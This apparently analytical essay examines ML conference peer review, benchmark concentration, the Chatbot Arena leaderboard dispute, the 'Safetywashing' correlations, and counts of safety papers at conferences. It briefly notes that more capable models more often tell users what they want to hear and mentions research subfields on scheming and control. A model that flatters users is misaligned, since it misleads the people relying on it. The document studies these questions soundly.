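Noise alone gives authors a reason to submit more papers. In the 2021 experiment, a rejected paper had a 14.9% chance of acceptance by the other committee. If an author sent it unchanged to three more conferences with the same odds, the chance of at least one acceptance would be 1 − 0.851³, or about 38%. This overestimates the chance for most rejected papers, because weak papers do badly everywhere and the average includes some papers that were unlucky. Even so, Cortes and Lawrence found that 427 of the papers NeurIPS rejected in 2014, about a third, were later published elsewhere.

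Noisy review can favor quick papers over careful ones. Take a hypothetical researcher who has time for either one careful paper or three quick ones. If reviewers could always tell the difference, they would accept the careful paper and reject all three quick ones. If they accept careful papers half the time and quick papers a quarter of the time, the researcher can expect 0.5 acceptances from the careful paper and 0.75 from the quick ones. The quick papers then add to reviewers' workload, which could make decisions even noisier, a cycle Jessica calls the "review death spiral".

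In a survey at NeurIPS 2021, the median author put a paper's chance of acceptance at about 70%, nearly three times the actual rate. The organisers of ICLR 2027 say that many established researchers, as well as newcomers, now feel pressure to produce far more papers with AI tools. They also report that many of the authors with more than 20 submissions to the previous conference had acceptance rates well below average. Such authors may still have more papers accepted than colleagues who submit fewer, and their publication lists don't show the rejections.

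It is less obvious that noise makes authors choose safe, recognisable contributions. Suppose a conference accepts papers whose average score is above 6, and a strong paper can expect 6.5. If its average has a standard deviation of half a point, it gets in 84% of the time. If the idea is unusual and divides reviewers, the standard deviation might rise to a full point, and the chance falls to 69%. For a weaker paper that can expect 5.5, the same change raises the chance from 16% to 31%. Researchers who expect to score above the threshold therefore have a reason to avoid controversial work, while those who expect to score below it may gain from trying something unusual.

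In practice, peer review probably encourages caution. A doctoral student who needs one or two acceptances before graduating can't wait for luck in reviewing to even out, and an area chair may well hesitate to accept a paper that one reviewer strongly dislikes. The safest paper addresses a recognisable problem, shows a clear improvement and includes the comparisons that reviewers usually request. A record score on a safety benchmark fits that description as well as a faster training method does, but conceptual safety work doesn't. The incentive mainly favours familiar forms of work, and it favours capabilities research to the extent that those forms are more common there.

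### Testing for bias against safety papers

None of these studies measures whether reviewers are biased against safety papers. Comparing the average scores of safety and capability submissions wouldn't establish whether they are, because the papers might differ in quality and reviewers in different areas may have different standards. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) states the second problem in its title.

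A randomised trial could get around both. *Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, 2020) used one to study a different bias, against papers that a similar conference had already rejected. It recruited 133 students and recent graduates to review 19 papers under conditions much like those of a real conference, and tested how news of an earlier rejection affected their judgment. Reviewers who were told of a rejection underrated quality the most of the four criteria.

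To test how reviewers treat safety work, researchers would need papers that can honestly be presented as either reducing harmful behaviour or improving performance. A method that stops a language model from making things up would work, because it makes the model both safer and more useful. The authors would write one version with each framing, keeping the methods, experiments and results identical. Each reviewer would see only one version, chosen at random. The researchers would have to assign reviewers before anyone could bid on papers, because people who care about safety might otherwise choose the safety versions and hide a bias in the wider community.

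If the safety version got lower marks for significance but the same marks for soundness, reviewers would evidently think the goal less important. If it also got lower marks for soundness, they would be holding identical evidence to a higher standard. To separate these effects from a preference for measurable work, half of the papers in each group could lead with a benchmark score and half with a detailed analysis of the same results.

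A small bias in review scores could substantially lower acceptance rates. Under the 2014 model, with three reviewers per paper and decisions based only on average scores, a penalty of 0.3 points out of ten would cut a typical group's acceptance rate from 23% to about 17%. Detecting a penalty of that size four times out of five would take roughly 530 reviews, each by a different person. A trial with 133 reviews could reliably detect only penalties of about 0.6 points or more. At two hours per review, the larger trial would take about 1,060 hours, less than 1% of the time Arbuzov and colleagues estimate reviewers spent on NeurIPS 2026.

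Even a well-run trial would miss any bias against conceptual safety research, which nobody could plausibly rewrite as a performance improvement, and it couldn't count the papers that researchers never wrote because they expected rejection.

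## How benchmarks and leaderboards direct research effort

The comparisons that reviewers request are easiest to supply when a benchmark already exists. A benchmark can therefore influence what researchers work on long before a reviewer sees their paper.

### From a dataset to a research agenda

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) divides a typical benchmark into a problem (what a model should predict), a standard dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a public leaderboard. In MNIST, a famous early example, models identify handwritten digits, and the leaderboard ranks the models by the share of digits they get right.

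With a benchmark, a new doctoral student doesn't have to argue that the problem matters, collect data or invent a measure of success. The student can download the data, modify the current best method and see whether the score rises. If it does, the student has the main claim of a paper, and other groups will start from the new method. A researcher who thinks the problem is badly posed has a harder job, because they have to persuade readers of that before they can show a result.

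The benchmark system began as a way for a funder to check what it was paying for. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces it to 1985, when Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a contest. Researchers would build programs to transcribe recordings they had never heard, the most accurate program would win the grant, and everyone would have to share their methods. In 1987 a statistical model from BBN Technologies narrowly beat a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University, and the next year it won decisively. Linguists had derided such models as "dumb engineering". The first benchmark therefore helped an unfashionable approach, which is evidence against the criticism that benchmarks are conservative.

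But DARPA also chose the tasks, and it measured only accuracy. Koch and Peterson illustrate why the choice of measure matters. Early machine learning papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, so a method that learned from little data looked good. Tables that list only accuracy have largely replaced those plots, so researchers have lost one reason to work on methods that need less data.

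Koch and Peterson say that state-of-the-art results became necessary, though not sufficient, for acceptance at the major venues. Their claim seems too strong for today's conferences, since most abstracts in Oh's count of papers from 2025 never mention the state of the art.

### How far the field narrowed

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured how heavily researchers relied on a few datasets between 2015 and 2020. Their data came from Papers With Code, a catalogue built by volunteers and Facebook's AI researchers. The main analysis covered 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as facial recognition. For each task they computed a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality:

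G = (sum of |x_i − x_j| over all pairs i, j) / (2 × n² × x̄).

Here x_i is the number of times papers used dataset i, n is the number of datasets, and x̄ is the average number of uses per dataset. Koch and colleagues multiplied the result by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. A score of 0 means papers use all datasets equally, and 1 means they all use the same one. Suppose papers use a task's four datasets 70, 10, 10 and 10 times. The differences add up to 360, and dividing by 2 × 16 × 25 gives 0.45, or 0.60 after the correction. The median task in 2020 also scored 0.60.

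Adjusted for the size and age of each task, the coefficient rose by 0.113 over the five years, though it rose less in language processing. Although 62.5% of the datasets in the median task were made for that task, 57.8% of the usage went to datasets borrowed from other tasks. Only 7.49% of papers on image generation tested their methods on a dataset designed for that purpose.

Koch and colleagues found that twelve institutions had introduced the datasets that account for more than half of all dataset use. They suspect that this lets a few companies, governments and universities shape the field's agenda, but they did not test that. They also accept that some concentration is healthy, because scores are comparable only when many people use the same data. The study won a best paper award in the NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks track, so conferences sometimes honour criticism of benchmarks.

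Koch and Peterson studied methods instead of datasets. They interviewed 45 people and searched about 90,000 papers, published at 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018, for keywords linked to five approaches to AI. Publications on deep learning (neural networks with many layers) began rising sharply in 2013. Work on the other approaches stayed roughly level, so their share of the growing field shrank. The turning point was AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest. It had 60 million parameters, while LeNet, a 1989 network of nearly the same design, had about 10,000.

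Koch and Peterson argue that when a record score is what makes a paper significant, the safest career choice is to make a small change to the method that holds the current record. They also attribute the field's narrowing to graphics chips, large datasets and the companies that could pay for both. The timing supports this explanation. Benchmarks had organised the field since the late 1980s, yet several families of methods competed for about 25 years because none could do much better than the others with the computers and data of the time. Benchmarks alone evidently didn't narrow the field, but they did make it move quickly to one approach once that approach could reliably turn money into higher scores.

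These figures are from before people began using one language model for almost any task, so they don't measure concentration today. Koch and Peterson also concede that the narrow approach may have brought AI closer to its founders' goal of general intelligence than free exploration had.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

On Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that has become commercially important, visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The organisers turn the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents. On the Elo scale used in chess, a competitor with a 50-point lead is expected to win about 57% of the time.

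Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies could test several unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

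Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result because every score contains some luck. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine in between. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals for the identical models overlap. They do, but a company that can pick the higher score still benefits from the noise.

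The two sides disagree widely about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues describe the result of their simulation in two ways, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions and as a gain of about 50 points from 20. LMArena replied that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes arrive. The experiment with identical models allows a rough check. If its intervals are 95% intervals, luck gives each score a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical models would on average score about 22 points too high, which is enough to pass several rivals but well short of 100.

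New votes correct for luck, but they don't remove the advantage of choosing the version that Arena's voters like best. LMArena considers this advantage a good thing, since a benchmark should help companies find their best model. Whether it is good depends on how well visitors' preferences between two answers match what people need from a model. Singh and colleagues found that raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but helped little on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as judge, so the experiment doesn't show that the gain would be the same with human voters. The result still suggests that a company can improve its model on Arena's kind of question without making it much better in general.

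Large companies also get more data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (models anyone can download) received 29.7% between them. Part of the dispute over these figures is about what counts as an open model. LMArena says open models account for 40.9%, not the 8.8% it attributes to the critics. But the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models, and adding the critics' estimate for open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%.

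Arena has since changed some of its rules. According to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, companies may still test several versions of a model and receive the results privately. If a company then releases one, its score is preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Arena also publishes a list of retired models, as critics had asked, but it has not adopted their main proposal, to publish every score. The new votes therefore help correct for scores that were high by chance, but companies can still tailor models to the leaderboard.

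### The case for shared tasks

The best-known defences of benchmarks start from how quickly machine learning has advanced. Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, credits this speed to three practices more than to any single invention: sharing data, sharing code that others can rerun, and competing on challenges with a public score. Donoho calls the result frictionless reproducibility. A researcher can rerun another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, change something and report whether the score went up.

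Progress slows if shared data, shared code or a scored challenge is missing. In Netflix's million-dollar prize contest, which ended in 2009, teams had common data and a common score but did not widely share code, so others could not easily build on their work. When researchers share data and code without a challenge, a wide audience has no particular score to try to beat. Donoho doesn't think contests are enough by themselves, because an entry can win a close one through random adjustments. Other researchers have to review the winning entry critically to find out whether it discovered anything.

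Shared tasks also help newcomers, because a rich institution pays to collect and label the data once and then anyone can use it. The system that benchmarks replaced was much less open, and a student without a famous supervisor would probably prefer to compete on a leaderboard. From the 1960s to the 1980s, DARPA gave a few leading researchers at Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and MIT grants of two to three million dollars a year with few conditions. Edward Feigenbaum, who benefited from this arrangement, recalled that students of the right professors were "in" and everyone else was out.

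Moritz Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts the usual criticisms of benchmarks and asks why they worked anyway. Machine learning researchers put their test data on the internet and reused it for years, although statisticians advise keeping such data locked away because people who test against it repeatedly will end up fitting its quirks. Yet models rank in much the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, as on ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset that matches ImageNet in size but otherwise differs from it as much as possible. When they retrained the main ImageNet-era networks on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. The scores themselves did not carry over between datasets.

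Other evidence is less reassuring. Diaz-Rodriguez cites work showing that the choice of test set often decides which method looks best, and Oh found that many leaders on public leaderboards had fragile leads. This may be compatible with the more reassuring evidence, since a large improvement such as AlexNet's would show up on almost any set of photographs, while a lead of a tenth of a point might disappear on a different dataset.

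Hardt also thinks rankings of language models are becoming less stable than earlier model rankings were. Language models learn from vast amounts of web text, so a weaker model may score higher because it saw more material like the test. Giving every model the same practice data before testing can correct for this. When people combine many tests into one ranking, adding a weak model can change the order at the top, and this problem has no perfect correction.

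Much of the practical defence of benchmarks also applies to safety research. A student with a new way to detect deception would benefit from shared data and code and an agreed score just as much as a student with a faster training method. Hardt's argument is harder to extend because it holds only if a high rank reflects the property people care about, and on many safety benchmarks a high rank mostly reflects general ability.

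### How safety scores follow capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared safety scores with a general capability score. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability progress as safety progress, whether or not anyone intends to mislead. Hendrycks co-wrote both this paper and *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*.

They began with 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, common sense and medical knowledge, and put the results in a grid with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark would count for more just because its scores were more spread out. Principal component analysis then found the weights that separate the models most when the columns are added together. The capability score of model i is

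w_1 × z_i1 + w_2 × z_i2 + … + w_12 × z_i12,

where z_i1 is the model's rescaled result on the first benchmark and w_1 is that benchmark's weight. Among the 26 chat models they tested, this one number captured 70.8% of the variation in results. Llama-3 70B Instruct scored 4.58, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat scored −7.56.

The second step was to see whether safety benchmarks put the same models in the same order. Ren and colleagues reversed some scales so that a higher score always meant a safer model. They then computed Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks. Without ties, it is

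1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. If five models have the same order on both lists except that two neighbours swap places, the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. A correlation of 1 means identical orders and −1 means opposite ones. They repeated the calculation with the computing power used in training, which they knew or could estimate for 21 of the 26 models.

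| Benchmark | What a high score indicates | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| ANLI | Handles questions chosen to fool older models | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that a judge model prefers | 0.79 | 0.80 |
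| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| AdvGLUE | Copes with typos and rewording | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Chatbot Arena | Gives answers that people prefer | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| AdvGLUE++ | Copes with stronger rewording attacks | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| GCG | Resists computer-generated attack text | −0.28 | −0.09 |
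| Human Jailbreaks | Resists people's tricks for getting harmful answers | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Avoids biased guesses | −0.37 | −0.18 |
| TAP | Resists attacks written by another model | −0.43 | −0.23 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's view | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP (three subjects) | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 | −0.83 to −0.91 |

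Ren and colleagues count correlations below 0.40 as low. Their capability benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, so ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench follow general ability more closely than one capability benchmark typically follows another. QuALITY and GPQA appear in the table because researchers use them to study scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't easily judge. Both mostly measure how well a model answers hard questions.

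A high correlation means that a developer can expect a better safety score from a bigger model without using any safety technique. The last column shows that someone who knew only how much computing power went into each model could predict the order on TruthfulQA quite well. A leaderboard for TruthfulQA would then encourage much the same work as a leaderboard for mathematics. Because correlation measures only order and not the size of the gain, Ren and colleagues also checked how steeply scores rise with capability.

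Calibration shows how a metric can mix safety and capability. The Brier score, where lower is better, is the sum of a calibration error and a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. A model that is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A second model that is always certain and is right 90% of the time is overconfident, yet it gets a much better score of 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.10. Across chat models, ranking by Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with ranking by accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a metric that keeps only the calibration error.

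Some scores were negatively correlated with capability. More capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, and they knew more that could help someone build a weapon. Scaling up a model would therefore make these scores worse unless its developers acted to prevent it. A leaderboard for one of these properties would give researchers a reason to do work that isn't already part of capability research.

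The figures also limit how far Hardt's defence applies. ANLI and TAP both supposedly measure robustness to attack, but their correlations with capability are 0.82 and −0.43, so the correlation between their rankings can't be higher than about 0.17. A high rank on one therefore gives little reason to expect a high rank on the other, whereas ImageNet rankings held up on very different images.

### Objections to the correlation test

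One objection is that a property can improve with scale and still make people safer. A model that avoids misconceptions is better than one that repeats them, whatever caused the improvement. Ren and colleagues don't deny this, but they advise safety researchers to leave such properties to the people already building bigger models and work on problems that would remain as models grow. This is reasonable as long as the trend continues and the benchmark measures the failure that matters. A more capable model isn't necessarily safer overall, since it may also know more about weapons.

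Alignment researchers might also object that the test doesn't measure what worries them, which is that a system's abilities will carry over to unfamiliar situations while its intended goals will not. Scores on ordinary questions wouldn't reveal that. Ren and colleagues answer that current alignment benchmarks would then fail to measure what alignment researchers care about, and the two sides could agree on this. But the paper also calls alignment theory counterproductive as a guide to research. The correlations can't establish that, because a research area can be important even if its benchmarks are bad.

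The correlations also compare different models, while many safety papers apply a new method to a single model. If the model stays fixed, even the Brier score can show whether a method improved calibration. Ren and colleagues reply that people forget such conditions once a benchmark becomes popular. BBQ, for example, includes questions with clear answers as a check on its ambiguous ones. Scores on the clear questions correlate at 0.77 with capability, yet Google DeepMind reported them as a safety result. This is only one case, but it shows a developer doing what Ren and colleagues warn about.

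Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. A benchmark that gave models random scores would have a correlation near zero. If reviewers began to demand low correlations, authors could satisfy them with tests that measure nothing useful.

The estimates are also rough. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.68, and related models from one company are not independent evidence. The true correlation for AdvGLUE++, measured at 0.46, could easily fall on the other side of the cutoff. The values near 0.8 and −0.8 are much more reliable.

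Finally, the figures describe models from 2024 or earlier, and such correlations can change. Ren and colleagues think ANLI may have measured something distinct from general ability before models improved. The correlation for jailbreak resistance could turn positive if the companies with the most capable models also put the most work into defending them, even if scaling alone had no effect. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend that authors report the correlation with every new safety benchmark, and that developers check it again as training methods change.

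## How much safety work the conferences accept

Safety research now has plenty of benchmarks, good and bad, and the main conferences accept far more of it than they used to. In 2026, researchers measured the increase by classifying all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had accepted since 2019. Their 2026 figures leave out NeurIPS, which comes last in the year.

### Growth since 2019

The researchers used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to assign each paper to one of four classes based on its title and abstract: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. They intended the safety class for work on frontier systems and on systems with unintended goals. The general capabilities class included everything left over, even pure theory, so its size is a poor measure of how much capability work the conferences accept.

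| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The number of accepted papers more than quadrupled, but the number of safety papers rose 111-fold, so safety's share grew about 25-fold. The sharpest rise came between 2023 and 2024. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and the 2024 conferences were the first for which all authors had most of a year to respond to it.

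The 2026 total is so close to the number of papers ICLR and ICML accepted that it must include nearly all of ICML's 743 position papers. ICML had no position paper category in 2019, and position papers may well be about safety more often than other papers. But even if a third of them were about safety, leaving out all 743 would lower the 2026 safety share only to 6.7%.

The researchers acknowledge that their count omits rejected papers and the large part of safety research that appears in workshops, preprints, reports and blog posts. The line between safety and neighbouring classes is also fuzzy. They wanted to rate each paper's relevance to existential risk, but found that language models were bad at it and that people's judgments could conflict. Some of the 2,328 safety papers may therefore have little to do with realistic dangers.

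A second count gives almost the same trend. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) classified 69,290 main-track papers from 2020 to 2025 at ten conferences, including the same three. Safety's share rose from 0.5% to 6.4%, and was 3.1% over the whole period, compared with 3.2% in the three-conference count. Both counts used DeepSeek models and nearly the same four classes, so they could easily share the same mistakes, which makes their agreement less reassuring.

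Silva checked samples with a model from a different family, Gemma 4. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether a paper belonged in safety or ethics at all, but 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was one of its main aims. Corrected for chance, the second figure is only 0.46, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A human reader who looked at 34 of these disagreements sided with Silva's main model in 29. The overall trend is probably sound, but the label on any single paper is less reliable.

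### Which subfields get in

Both counts also sorted safety papers into subfields.

| Subfield | What researchers do | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Silva, ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Work out what happens inside a network | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | Train models to behave as intended | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | Make models withstand deliberate attacks | 298 | 127 |
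| Red-teaming | Attack models to find their weaknesses | 286 | 422 |
| Safeguards | Build filters and other protections | 199 | 124 |
| Scalable oversight | Supervise models on tasks people can't easily judge | 164 | 113 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Test for abilities such as helping to build weapons | 55 | 11 |
| Monitoring | Watch models for signs of trouble | 53 | 18 |
| Multi-agent safety | Study risks that arise when AI systems interact | 45 | 19 |
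| Scheming and deception | Study models that mislead people | 34 | 14 |
| Agent foundations | Develop theory about goal-directed systems | 27 | 37 |
| Policy and governance | Study rules for AI | 26 | 21 |
| Control | Limit the harm a model could do even if it tried | 9 | 2 |
| Strategy and forecasting | Study how AI may develop and how to prepare | 8 | 6 |
| Model organisms | Give a model a dangerous trait in order to study it | 5 | 3 |
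| Biorisk | Study AI's role in biological dangers | 3 | 1 |
| AI welfare | Ask whether AI systems have interests that matter | 2 | 1 |

Silva had two further groups, evaluations of harm and trustworthiness (91 papers) and auditing (13).

The first four subfields make up 73% of the three-conference total. Silva points out that few papers address the catastrophes used to argue publicly for safety research. Control, scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk account for 28 of the 2,182 safety papers in Silva's count, or 1.3%. Their share is higher in the three-conference count, at 101 papers (4.3%), perhaps because that count includes 2026 and most of these topics are new.

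The two counts differ on which safety subfield was largest in the early years. In the three-conference count, it was adversarial robustness from 2020 to 2022. In Silva's count, interpretability and related work made up 56% of safety papers in 2020. But the counts included only 26 and 34 safety papers for 2020, so a few borderline cases could have changed which subfield came first.

Most of the growth came from people with no visible tie to the organised safety community. The three-conference researchers searched the full text of safety papers for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and had a language model check each match. They found ties to these groups in 5 of the 9 papers from 2019, and in 150 (16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text they could retrieve. They estimate that they missed about a tenth of the affiliations, and counting those would raise the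 2026 share by less than two percentage points.

Among charitable funders, Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers and the Long-Term Future Fund, the next most frequent, in 10. Google DeepMind has at least one affiliated author on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. When only the lead organisation counts, Google DeepMind has 42 papers, fewer than the mentoring programme MATS (48) and the Montreal institute Mila (46). The researchers admit that they credited Mila more generously than they credited companies.

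### How the definition changes the count

Of the 55,794 papers, 2,328 (4.2%) are about safety. Nearly half of those safety papers are about interpretability or alignment training. Excluding these two subfields leaves 1,214 safety papers, or 2.2% of all the papers.

The 2.2% is best treated as a low estimate because it leaves out interpretability and alignment training entirely, and some of that work tries to detect deception or stop models from causing harm. There is a case for excluding them, since interpretability can help people build better models as well as safer ones, and alignment training includes borderline methods such as training from human feedback. For example, P-GenRM, one of the ICLR 2026 orals in papers.cool's list of accepted papers, *ICLR.2026*, describes a method for predicting which answers a particular user will prefer. The paper presents it as personalised alignment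 and reports record benchmark results, with an average gain of about 2.3%, but a company would probably call it a product improvement.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, defined safety work differently. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, including workshop papers and demonstrations. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove false matches. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 matched both.

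Silva found 1,882 of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers in the ten-conference collection and compared the labels. Silva classed only 27% of them as safety, 31% as reliability and explanation, 32% as general machine learning and 10% as ethics. Roytburg and Miller count work on robustness and uncertainty in any system as safety, while Silva reserves the label for work on highly capable systems. A method that keeps an image classifier accurate in fog could therefore be safety research in Roytburg and Miller's count but not in Silva's. The two counts agreed much more on ethics, where 81% of the papers kept their label.

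| Count | Papers considered | Share counted as safety |
|---|---|---|
| Three conferences, 2019–2026 | 55,794 | 4.2% |
| The same, without interpretability and alignment training | 55,794 | 2.2% |
| Silva, 2020–2025 | 69,290 | 3.1% |
| Roytburg and Miller, safety keywords only | 102,329 | 2.8% |
| Strauss and colleagues, academic papers on generative AI | 3,140 | 13.9% |
| Strauss and colleagues, company papers on generative AI | 1,272 | 20.0% |

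The figures from Strauss and colleagues are much higher partly because they include reliability and partly because they compare safety only with other generative AI research. A writer could therefore accurately cite 2% to argue that the field neglects safety or 20% to argue that companies take it seriously.

The definition also affects the growth rate. Few systems before 2020 were capable enough to count as frontier models today, so a category for work on such models was bound to be nearly empty in 2019. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review with a broader scope, found that publications increased from 2016. Much of that work was on safe reinforcement learning, such as keeping a system from doing damage while it explores. Under a definition that broad, safety would have started from a higher share and grown less than 25-fold.

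### Safety and ethics as separate communities

Roytburg and Miller studied whether safety and ethics researchers write papers together. They built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in their collection, linking coauthors. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. The figure is 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than both because a collaboration between the two communities counts against each of them separately but only once in the total. For each such collaboration, there were about 2.8 within safety and 2.1 within ethics.

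These percentages are consistent only if every author belongs to one side or the other. But 51% of the authors in the network had keywords from both lists. Roytburg and Miller seem to have either left these authors out of the calculation or assigned them to a side, and either choice would make the two sides look more separate than they are.

Some of Roytburg and Miller's other evidence is weaker than it looks. They infer that contact between the communities depends on a few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains linking the two. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration has nothing to do with the divide. Reachability is better evidence, since 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics author were connected within five steps, compared with 21.5% under random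 labels.

Conferences don't let recent co-authors review each other's papers, so if many of the experts on a topic have worked together, more of its papers may go to reviewers who don't know it well. None of these studies measured whether that happens.

Silva made the ten-conference count to test whether safety research deals with racism, and found that it almost never does. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mention race and none names Black communities in its abstract. This is partly because Silva's rules classify most work on social bias as ethics. Silva therefore also checked the wording of all 254 papers that focus on race, however they were classified, and found only 3 that describe the harm in safety terms. Some of the others show that safety measures, such as filters for toxic language, treat speakers of African American English worse. A developer who read only safety papers could easily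 miss these findings.

### Acceptance rates by subject

A rising share of accepted papers doesn't show that reviewers treat safety fairly, because it also depends on how many safety papers people submit:

share of accepted papers = share of submissions × (safety acceptance rate / overall acceptance rate).

The three-conference study classified only accepted papers, so it doesn't show whether reviewers accepted safety papers at a higher or lower rate than others. Safety's share of accepted papers in 2026 was 8.3%. Given that share and ICLR's overall acceptance rate of 27.4%, reviewers would have accepted 19% of safety submissions if safety made up 12% of all submissions, and 38% if it made up 6%.

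The formula does show that reviewers can't have produced most of the growth. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* sorted 50,289 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026 into topics and compared the 146 topics with enough papers. Acceptance rates ranged from 18.3% for recognition to 46.0% for radiance fields, a way of building 3D scenes from photographs. Even if safety had moved from the bottom of that range to the top, its relative acceptance rate would have risen only 2.5-fold. The remaining tenfold growth would have to come from researchers submitting more safety papers.

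The best evidence on how reviewers treat those papers is from ICLR 2024, where authors chose a subject area for each submission. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) counts 535 papers in the area for societal considerations, which included fairness, safety and privacy. According to *From Replication to Redesign*, human reviewers accepted 30% of the area's papers, against 31% for the whole conference, with papers withdrawn after review counted as rejections. With about 535 papers, a one-point difference could easily be due to chance. The acceptance rate was 50% for learning theory and 32% for robotics.

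*Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable* lists the same area among the most disadvantaged of 2024, though it says an ambiguous label may be partly responsible. That listing is hard to reconcile with a 30% acceptance rate. Neither paper separates safety from fairness and privacy, so safety work could have done better or worse than the area as a whole.

*ICLR 2026 Submission Storm*, a forum post from October 2025 by a user called root, sorts 19,658 ICLR 2026 submissions by area and lists 1,512 (7.7%) under alignment, fairness and safety. The post predates the decisions, but at the overall acceptance rate, ICLR would have accepted 414 of those 1,512 submissions. Anyone could count the real number because ICLR makes its decisions public, but nobody seems to have published a breakdown.

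The three-conference count can't give a reliable acceptance rate for safety papers. If safety made up 8.3% of ICLR's 5,355 accepted papers, the same share as at the two 2026 conferences combined, that would be about 445 papers, or 29% of the area's 1,512 submissions. This is close to the overall acceptance rate, but the 445 and the 1,512 cover different sets of papers. The area includes fairness and privacy papers that the count would leave out, and many safety papers go to other areas. Another 689 submissions were under explainable AI, which probably includes a lot of interpretability research.

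The area that includes safety received about 7.3% of submissions in 2024 and 7.7% in 2026, so it grew only slightly faster than the conference as a whole. Over the same period, safety's share of accepted papers doubled in the three-conference count. Safety may have displaced fairness and privacy within the area, authors may have submitted more safety papers under language models, or reviewers may have become more favorable to safety papers. The figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

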